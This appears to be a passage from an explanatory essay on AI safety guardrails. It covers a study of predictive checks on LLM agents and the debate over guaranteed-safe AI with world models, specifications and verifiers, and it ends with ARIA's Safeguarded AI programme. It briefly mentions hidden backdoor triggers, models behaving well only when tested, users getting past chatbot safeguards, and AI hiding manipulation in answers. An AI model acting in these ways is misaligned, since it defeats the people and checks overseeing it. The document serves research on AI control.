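A theorem limits the error in the computed probability if there are enough recorded runs. The household chains would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs each for that probability to be within 0.1 of the true value with 95 percent confidence. The experiments used 30 runs each, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them. It also doesn't cover errors from badly chosen facts, such as the café robot's "has charge", which is too coarse no matter how many runs are recorded.

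### Optional advice and enforced checks

A predictive guardrail may make an agent safer because its forecasts are good, or only because it keeps interrupting the agent. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares three conditions to try to separate these explanations.

- **No prediction.** The agent chooses its actions alone.
- **Optional advice.** The agent can ask a predictor about an action, and may ignore the answer.
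- **Enforced checks.** A program submits the agent's proposals to the predictor and blocks those that it rates as too risky. The agent must then revise the action, and the program checks the new version.

The environment's ordinary permissions and restrictions apply in all three. Four language models served as agents, and each used a copy of itself as the predictor.

One test environment, HarnessAudit, consists of digital workflows with limits on which tools, files and information an agent may use. Its safety score starts at 100 and loses points for violations. A second score measures whether the agent's actions suited the task, and a third gives credit for full or partial completion. Each cell below gives the scores without prediction, with optional advice and with enforced checks, in that order.

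| Agent | Safety | Suitable actions | Task completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 85.2 / 84.0 / 88.0 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 84.9 / 85.0 / 85.1 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 81.1 / 79.2 / 80.6 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 81.8 / 80.6 / 81.6 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 |

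The other environment, IS-Bench, consists of simulated household tasks. The percentages in the next table follow the same order. "Safe success" means the agent completed the task and passed the safety checks. The benchmark doesn't produce a verdict for every run, so the table gives safe successes as a share of all runs and as a share of the runs with a verdict.

| Agent | Task success | Safe success, all runs | Safe success, judged runs | Failed actions |
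|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 77.6 / 77.6 / 77.6 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 | 31.4 / 34.8 / 31.3 | 21.8 / 17.4 / 17.0 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 96.2 / 96.8 / 92.6 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 | 23.0 / 23.6 / 43.7 | 9.9 / 10.2 / 11.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 98.7 / 96.6 / 94.2 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 | 34.1 / 35.3 / 28.2 | 8.4 / 6.3 / 8.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 97.5 / 95.0 / 94.0 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 | 29.4 / 23.5 / 31.6 | 6.1 / 7.2 / 12.7 |

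On the digital workflows, enforced checks raised all four agents' safety scores by 2.7 to 10.1 points, but three of the agents completed less work. Optional advice had no consistent effect. It lowered Qwen's safety score, including when Zhao and colleagues replaced the predictor with Gemini and then with DeepSeek. Qwen's score without prediction ranged from 76.8 to 78.8 across these three comparisons, so differences of a point or two probably mean little.

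The household results are harder to interpret. GPT-5.6-Terra's rate of safe success was 27.5 percent without prediction and 22.0 percent when it could consult the predictor. It never did, so the forecasts can't explain the drop. Either the drop is due to chance, or having the tool available changed how the agent worked. The only large improvement was Gemini's under enforced checks, and GLM got worse under the same checks.

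Enforced checks also use many more tokens. On the digital workflows, the average task took 134,711 tokens without prediction, 288,096 with optional advice and 850,448 with enforced checks, or about 6.3 times as many as without prediction. On the household tasks, enforced checks took about 3.2 times as many tokens as no prediction.

Optional advice did so little partly because the agents rarely asked for it. They consulted the predictor in 25 to 47 percent of the digital workflows and in at most 16 percent of the household tasks. In the workflows, they changed their next action after about nine in ten consultations, but the recorded rate at which an unsafe action became safe was between 0 and 20 percent.

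*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) reports that, outside the setting of guardrails too, many agents didn't call a world model even where it would have improved their foresight. Larger or more capable models called it less often. When agents did call it, they often simulated only one future, or overrode the simulation with their own overconfident reasoning. If this pattern holds, an optional check may become less useful as agents improve.

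### Forecasts several steps ahead

Zhao and colleagues also tested seven predictors on recorded runs, without letting them influence an agent. Each predictor received the situation and the proposed action, and had to predict whether that action or a particular later one would break a rule. The later action came up to five steps after the proposed one in the digital workflows and up to two steps after it in the household tasks.

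The important measure is recall, the share of risky actions that the predictor flags. If 10 of 100 actions are risky and a predictor flags three of them and nothing else, its accuracy is 93 percent but its recall is 30 percent. Several predictors had high accuracy but low recall, and for several of them recall fell sharply after the first action. For Qwen3.5-27B on the workflows, recall was lower at every later step than at the first in all four versions of the test. But Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict how agents' environments change, had fairly stable recall when it judged the later action directly, and in some household results recall recovered at the last step.

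This test is harder than a safety check needs to be. Judging the sixth action, counting the proposed one as the first, requires predicting that action and the four in between. Judging whether deleting the logs is safe requires predicting what the deletion makes possible or impossible, but not what the agent will do next. Poor recall at the sixth step therefore reflects errors in predicting both the environment and the agent.

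On the household tasks, low recall was especially common when the predictors received general safety advice or rules from other tasks instead of the rules for the task at hand.

### A high safety score with almost no work done

Zhao and colleagues altered the feedback in the enforced checks to test whether agents use the content of the forecasts. In one version they reversed it, so the program blocked actions the predictor rated safe and allowed those it rated risky. In another they replaced the forecast with a trial run, in which the program carried out the proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and checked the result. The table gives the safety score followed by task completion on the digital workflows.

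| Feedback | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 76.8 / 83.6 | 64.4 / 85.7 | 69.5 / 88.1 |
| Real forecasts | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| Reversed forecasts | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100.0 / 4.7 |
| Trial run in a copy | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

The reversed check, which is systematically wrong, gets the best safety score for all three agents, probably because most proposed actions are harmless. If an agent proposes 20 actions and the predictor considers 18 of them safe, the reversed check blocks those 18. This leaves the agent few chances to break a rule. The score deducts points only for broken rules, so the café robot that waits at its dock forever would get 100.

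A safety score therefore has to be read beside the amount of work completed. Dividing the safety points lost by the completion score gives a rough measure of safety lost per unit of work. Qwen lost 9.9 safety points for 13.7 points of completion with reversed forecasts, and 23.2 for 83.6 without a guardrail, so it lost 2.6 times as much safety per unit of work with reversed forecasts. But the ratio is misleading for Gemini, which gets a perfect result because it lost no safety points, although it did almost nothing.

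The same comparison is more favourable to ProbGuard's monitor. Without the monitor, there were 0.68 unsafe runs for every completed task. Cancelling tasks at random would reduce both numbers in proportion and leave this ratio unchanged. The strictest setting lowered the ratio to 0.25, so the chain does pick out dangerous runs. But at least 87 percent of runs at that setting ended safely but without completing the task, which few owners would accept.

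When Zhao and colleagues replaced the predictor's explanations with unrelated text, Qwen's safety score rose to 88.6 and its completion score fell to 71.9. For Gemini, both scores fell. The evidence is weaker for their further conclusion that safety gains don't depend on what the forecasts contain. The altered feedback kept the predictor's judgment of whether the action was risky, so the program could still block the right actions. Qwen's result suggests that blocking protects without an explanation and that the explanation helps the agent find another way to finish its task.

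### Which failures a symbolic model would repair

A predictive guardrail can fail because the forecast is wrong, because the agent ignores a correct forecast, or because a correct forecast for one step does not reveal the danger of a sequence of steps.

One of Zhao and colleagues' household cases shows how a forecast can go wrong. The agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and advised switching off the strip. The agent tried, but the simulator didn't allow it. When the agent proposed pouring again, the strip was still live and nothing in the room justified a different verdict. Yet the predictor now put the risk at 0.45, below the limit of 0.7, on the grounds that careful pouring would manage the hazard. The guardrail let the agent pour, and the run failed both the safety check and the task.

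A symbolic model would fix this kind of error. It would record that the strip can't be switched off, and a rule against pouring water next to a live strip would give the same result every time the agent checked it. It would not help with dangers that are hard to put into named facts. In another case, the agent noticed without any predictor that details in an anonymous complaint could reveal who had written it, a danger that nobody can cover with a short list of preconditions and effects. The author of a symbolic model may also have left something out.

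A better predictive model doesn't help when an agent ignores a correct forecast. An agent that is free to overrule forecasts can overrule those of a readable model as easily as those of a neural one, and neither model helps an agent that never requests a forecast. The remedy is to put the check outside the agent, where it can block the action, and this works with any kind of predictor. When an agent trusts forecasts too much, however, the check limits the harm only if the forecasts are right. In one workflow, the agent treated a forecast of zero risk as confirmation and filed a compliance report, and the evaluator recorded an access violation in that run.

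The trial runs provide the best evidence about sequences of steps. Qwen scored only 84.7 for safety even though these runs show what a proposed action does in the copy, as judged by the available safety checks. Zhao and colleagues conclude that verifying single steps doesn't make a whole run safe. They don't report how many of the remaining violations came from combinations of steps and how many from actions the program didn't check or rules its checks didn't cover.

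A guardrail can stop some dangerous sequences just by keeping track of what has already happened. If a symbolic model records which files are confidential and which folder each is in, the guardrail can block the public link when the agent proposes it. For other sequences, the guardrail must also predict what will happen later. Suppose another program publishes the folder every night, and the agent is allowed to add files but not remove them. Moving the file there breaks no rule at that moment, and a trial run of the move would show nothing wrong, but afterwards the agent can't prevent the exposure. The folder is a dead end, like the café's terrace. The backward computation finds it if the model includes the nightly publication and the missing permission. A symbolic check on a language-model agent looks most practical for files and permissions, because much of this information already exists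 in machine-readable form.

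## The argument for requiring an explicit model, and the objections

Files and permissions are among the easiest things to model, and Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to model much more. They argue that above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should have to give a quantitative guarantee that their AI system is safe, just as aircraft and nuclear power plants have to pass strict certification. They expect such guarantees to rest on an explicit world model. Max Tegmark, a coauthor, goes further in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, proposing that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without them.

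The paper doesn't number the steps of its argument, but it needs six premises.

1. Tests can't bound the harm an AI system may do in situations that the tests didn't cover.
2. A bound that reaches those situations needs a model of what the system's actions would bring about.
3. People can build an adequate model.
4. People can specify which outcomes are unacceptable.
5. A verifier can establish that the system complies with the specification, according to the model.
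6. The deployed system will be held to the behaviour that was verified.

If tests aren't enough but nobody can build the model, requiring a guarantee amounts to a ban. Some people would welcome a ban, but banning powerful AI is a different proposal from using it safely. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the paper, answered its critics in early 2025 in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A comment under her post, evidently by the software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds, complains that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but current or near-future AI when they argue that guarantees are necessary. He grants that different people often make the two arguments.

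### A model, a specification and a verifier

The proposed design puts a world model, a safety specification and a verifier between a capable AI system and the world. The AI system can remain a black box. The verifier establishes whether an output, or the whole system, meets the specification according to the world model. A shield has the same structure, with the backward computation as its verifier.

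One example in Dalrymple and colleagues' paper is a laboratory that makes DNA to order. The specification requires the laboratory to reject any sequence that someone could use to produce a pathogen or a toxic chemical, and to accept sequences with beneficial uses. The world model describes how molecular structures cause disease. The laboratory makes a sequence only if an AI system can verify that the risk of a harmful application is below a cautiously chosen bound.

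The paper ranks verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. The lower levels are kinds of testing, from improvised trials to automated tools that search for inputs on which the system fails. At level 6, the search would cover every possible input if it ran forever. At level 8, we also know how much it has left uncovered when it stops. Level 9 gives an upper bound on the probability of failure, and this bound is certain to be correct relative to the model. At level 10, a person can also read the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need at least level 8.

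Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is easy, and a checker can be written in a few hundred lines of code. An untrusted AI system can therefore search for the proof, because the checker will reject a faulty one.

### How far tests reach

Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues give this as an example of serious failures that tests don't find. They add that someone could plant a hidden trigger in a model that is cryptographically hard to detect, and that a system might recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

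Testing can still give an estimate of the failure rate. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without the test driver stepping in, the paper infers that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. This inference is too strong, because a car with exactly that failure rate has a 37 percent chance of driving a million miles without a failure. With 95 percent confidence, we can conclude only that the rate is below about three per million miles. This bound holds only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to self-driving cars.

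The best objection is that engineers have always worked within such limits. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that failure rates for real systems mostly come from past experience, and that engineers treat them as estimates. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of construction brought the rate below 0.4 percent per decade. This is good evidence that theory makes things safer. But the 0.4 percent figure itself comes from counting collapsed bridges, so the example supports combining models with experience more than it supports a proof.

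### Whether the bound needs a model

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that the three-part design only moves the problem, because someone now has to convince him that the world model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time asking directly which dangers they worry about and why those dangers would or wouldn't arise.

Answering that question also takes a model of consequences, though an informal one. If the café owner explains that the robot won't strand itself because it always turns back in time, she is relying on beliefs about the battery and the distance to the dock. Writing those beliefs down as an explicit model takes more work, but it is worthwhile if a program can then find a way for the robot to get stranded that she overlooked. If a danger has only three or four causes, a conversation may be enough.

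Dalrymple and colleagues mention another way to do without a separate world model: extract a readable policy from the black box and prove things about that policy. They think this may be easier where a good enough world model is too hard to build, and harder where the policy is more complicated than the world it acts in. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a policy that plays chess well. They consider it an empirical question which route is easier in a given domain. But a proof about the policy alone doesn't cover what happens in the world when the agent acts.

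### Whether anyone can build the model

Dickson objects mainly to the model of how DNA causes disease. He argues that predicting precisely what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The data needed to start the simulation would be just as hard to get. Google's map of one millionth of a human brain took years of work and filled 1.4 petabytes.

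Ammann answers that a guarantee needs a model that is never wrong, but the model can be imprecise. To show that a virus can't infect people, one would compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and check whether the pair could let the virus in. Each comparison involves a patch of cell membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres. The check would be an over-approximation, so it would also reject some useful gene therapies. She concedes that the full system she proposes, which adds antibodies and monitoring, is beyond current capabilities.

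Another comment under her post, evidently by Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the paper, defends a much simpler proposal in which a biosafety board lists the permitted sequences and the proof has to show only that the machine makes nothing else. He is defending an earlier paper that he wrote with Tegmark, and the proposal doesn't match the example of an AI system that assesses each new order.

| Version of the check | What someone has to model | What it gets wrong or leaves out |
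|---|---|---|
| Simulate the infection | The virus and the whole body, for years | Nobody can do it |
| Compare proteins | Contacts between viral proteins and human cell surfaces | Harm by other routes, such as toxins; some useful therapies |
| Permit listed sequences only | The machine and its controls | Mistakes in the list; useful sequences that the board hasn't examined |

Dickson's objection defeats the first version but not the other two. However, as the model gets easier to build, the guarantee covers less of what people feared. With a list, a board again has to make the hard biological judgement, and no proof covers that judgement.

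Dickson accepts that AI will help with proofs, but sees little evidence that it will help with models before it becomes superintelligent, which would be too late. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft models for experts to audit, and cites WorldCoder as early evidence. WorldCoder is weak evidence because it assumed that every action has exactly one result. OneLife, a later system that allows for chance, ranked the real next state of a game first less than a fifth of the time.

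### Dangerous plans as evidence that models are possible

Dalrymple and colleagues also have a general reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model. In many of the scenarios that worry people most, an AI system makes complicated plans and carries them out reliably, which requires it to predict the world well. So if AI can become dangerous in this way, they argue, adequate world models must be possible.

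This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the world is too chaotic for useful prediction, but it doesn't show that a model good enough for carrying out a plan is good enough for checking one. To cut off a city's electricity, an AI system has to know which commands open which switches, but not which patients have ventilators at home or whether the water pumps will restart. A safety specification would be largely about such side effects, and the plan can succeed even if no one, including the AI system, can predict them.

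The planner also needs only one route that works. It can use an under-approximation, a model that omits much of what could happen, as long as the plan stays within the part the model gets right. A verifier has to rule out every harmful route, so it needs an over-approximation, a model that includes everything that could happen. An agent can also be reliable with poor forecasts if it watches the results and corrects itself. The café robot may nearly always get the can because it tries again after a failed grip, even if it can't predict which grips will fail. A verifier can't rely on retries when the step it judges is irreversible.

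Even if the AI system has a complete model, the model may exist only in a network's weights, where nobody can audit it. People could try to infer it from the system's choices, but a system planning harm has a reason to choose misleadingly. At best, then, the reply shows that a model can exist for the harms an AI system would cause on purpose. It gives no reason to expect a readable model that also covers accidents, or to expect one before the dangerous system arrives.

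### Assumptions that every method makes

The paper's other general reply is that every safety method rests on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and a world model only makes them explicit. This is true, and it answers critics who reject guarantees merely because they depend on a model. A thousand hours of trouble-free driving in the café is also evidence of safety only if we assume the next thousand will be similar.

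Stating an assumption is useful because other people can then challenge it. If an assumption in the model is that a seated customer needs at least one second to stand up, someone can test it by timing customers at the café. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to practice in other dangerous industries, where a regulator can challenge each premise of a safety assessment.

But the reply doesn't show that all methods need equally many assumptions. Locking up the drain cleaner takes fewer assumptions than proving that the robot will never open an unlocked cupboard. Ammann says only that it isn't clear that the guaranteed-safe approach needs more assumptions, or more contentious ones, than its rivals. Whether it does has to be settled case by case.

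Some of a model's assumptions are also unwritten. The model contains only the facts its author thought of, and anyone who relies on it assumes that nothing else matters. The café model doesn't include carpets, so an auditor who reads every line will find no false statement about them to correct. She has to notice the omission herself, as she would with any other method.

Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that if nobody can make a model accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it at all. That may be right, but most safety measures only make harm less likely, so a critic can accept the conclusion and still prefer measures that reduce the risk without guaranteeing an upper limit on it.

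### What a small error per step does to a guarantee

The paper also suggests including the model's uncertainty in the guarantee. Its formula for n steps, with a model error of probability at most ε at each step, is (1 − ε)ⁿ, so 1 percent per step over 100 steps leaves a guarantee of

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

If the café robot acts every ten seconds, 100 steps take about 17 minutes. Many model errors are harmless, so the robot won't necessarily have an accident in the other 63 percent of runs, but the proof doesn't cover any run that contains an error.

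The multiplication is valid if the chance of an error is at most 1 percent at every step, whatever happened in the earlier steps. Measuring an average error rate of 1 percent doesn't establish this, because very different patterns of errors can have the same average.

| How the errors fall in runs of 100 steps | Runs without any model error |
|---|---|
| Exactly one in every run | 0% |
| Independently of each other | 37% |
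| All in the same hundredth of the runs | 99% |

The first case could be one where every run passes the same door, which the model describes incorrectly. The last could be a café where the model is right every day except during street festivals.

Dickson expects guarantees to cover short periods at best. Ammann replies that short guarantees are still useful, because the system can run for a limited time and then stop unless the verifier approves the next stretch. But dividing the run this way doesn't by itself improve the overall guarantee. Ten steps have a guarantee of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, and ten such stretches again come to 0.37. The overall guarantee improves only if something detects model errors between or during the stretches. A monitor that catches 95 percent of these errors in time, and hands control to a safe backup, leaves an undetected error rate of 0.05 percent per step, which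 raises the guarantee over 100 steps to 0.95.

"In time" means while the backup can still rescue the system. Ammann describes a design in which a capable controller runs beside a simple, cautious one. The verifier checks only a couple of steps ahead, to confirm that the cautious controller could still bring the system back to safety. In the café, the capable controller may drive anywhere from which a simple "go home" program could still reach the dock. The verifier therefore doesn't have to predict the capable controller's behaviour. Someone still has to work out correctly which places the program can get home from, and a mistake about the kerb would be as serious as before.

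### Specifying harm when people are involved

Dickson's hardest case for the specification is a chatbot that must never spread misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead when someone shows it out of context, and the developer can't know whether a reply will end up in a private email or a political speech. It's also unclear whose beliefs the model would have to include.

Ammann largely concedes the point. She doesn't consider the approach promising for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what individual people do. It suits domains that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics don't dominate, such as electrical grids and supply chains. In these domains, the specification can mark some states as off limits without capturing everything people value. Narrow AI tools can help by looking for surprising cases that a draft specification allows.

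This restriction is reasonable, but it may not be enough for the systems Ammann wants to contain, which include AI able to exploit human psychology. Such a system might hide a message or a manipulation inside an answer that passes every check. She proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The system can then only give that answer or decline, so its choice carries at most one bit of information. The shortest route through the café can meet this condition if a fixed rule breaks ties, but a business plan can't. A commenter on the post asks what fraction of economically valuable work consists of tasks with a provably unique solution, but nobody in the discussion gives an estimate. Ammann also suggests a looser rule that limits how much information the choice of answer can carry. This would allow more tasks but leave more room for manipulation.

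### Verifying large systems

Hatfield-Dodds thinks trying to prove things about a large network directly is hopeless. Even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools, and a proof that treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact may not apply to the real program. Ammann agrees about the networks, but the design avoids the problem by checking what a network proposes rather than its weights, so the network's size doesn't affect the check.

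Proofs about ordinary software are also getting easier to produce. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, a summary of an Ars Technica report, a four-week project used AI agents to prove key security properties of parts of the protocol behind the messaging app Signal. When the researchers gave the system old versions with known flaws, it found the flaws and showed that the proof could not be completed. The project didn't cover the whole app, people reviewed the key stages, and earlier verification work by the Signal Foundation had made the task easier.

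This supports the premise about verification much more than the one about models. Dickson illustrates the difference with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that the lander's software was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20 percent of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would have cut the failure rate from about 50 to 40 percent.

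### Holding the deployed system to the proof

A buyer who receives a machine with a proof has to know that the proof describes that machine. Dickson thinks this would take continuous physical inspection, with access to hardware and source code that AI companies are unlikely to allow. With a chatbot on a distant server, the user can't tell which system is answering. Ammann proposes tamper-resistant hardware and cryptographic methods that tie a proof certificate to a particular system. These could replace much of the inspection, but she acknowledges that people would then have to trust the hardware.

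A certificate can't make people use the verified system. If an unverified system does more and costs less, many users will choose it. Hatfield-Dodds expects explicit, verified software to lose to machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that costs will fall because developers can reuse the same models and specifications for each new AI system. They also acknowledge that a technical solution isn't enough unless it is adopted globally. A British research programme aimed to make that adoption more likely.

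### Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government funding body, has given its Safeguarded AI programme £59 million. Dalrymple designed the programme and was its first director. According to ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), the aim was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that keeps other AI agents within agreed limits in a given application, such as balancing an electricity grid. ARIA wanted quantitative guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. It intended success in a few industries to persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only with gatekeepers.

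The programme has run since mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. Two of its three original parts have changed completely.

| Part | Original plan | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | A common language and platform for world models, specifications and proof certificates | Expanded, with more money and a wider scope |
| Machine learning | £18 million for one non-profit organisation to develop the AI capabilities | Cancelled in 2025 |
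| Applications | Safeguarded AI in energy, transport, telecommunications and healthcare | First projects funded, second round cancelled; now mainly cybersecurity |

ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) gives Dalrymple's reasons for the first cancellation. Every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the capabilities the £18 million was meant to buy would soon appear anyway, and that ARIA would more likely than not have chosen none of the applicants.

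ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the programme dropped the second round of applications because rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not be made openly available. The programme had wanted to demonstrate a way of deploying AI that would be much less risky than offering a general-purpose chat interface. But a gatekeeper can't contain an AI system that people can also use without one. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds in the programme's revised thesis of May 2026 (also titled *Safeguarded AI*) that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme's leaders thus no longer count on the last premise, at least for the most capable systems.

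The programme has so far delivered mostly groundwork. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, seven of them closed, which together are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of the modelling languages. In mid-2026 the agency described the toolkit as still being built and tested. Nine teams received funding for applications. One, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), set out to write safety specifications and test problems for AI that coordinates electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries. Another interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. ARIA has not announced a gatekeeper that controls a real grid, hospital or supply chain.

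In an early 2025 comment, Hatfield-Dodds called the whole approach vaporware and asked for a demonstration project. Another commenter thought this was unfair because the paper was less than a year old. The new plan won't settle their dispute quickly, because it starts where the critics already agreed that formal methods work. Ammann's thesis cites an American defence programme in which verified components, including a small operating-system core called seL4, withstood sustained attacks on real vehicles, one of them a manned helicopter. She wants AI to make such proofs practical for far more software, and hopes to extend the work later to energy, transport and medical devices. As machines take over the proofs, she expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to audit.

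Since September 2026, ARIA has been inviting teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs of its key properties, under clearly stated assumptions about the attacker. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate partner tries to break each verified system. If the partner breaks a system whose proof is correct, the fault must lie in the stated properties, the assumptions, or something the proof left out.
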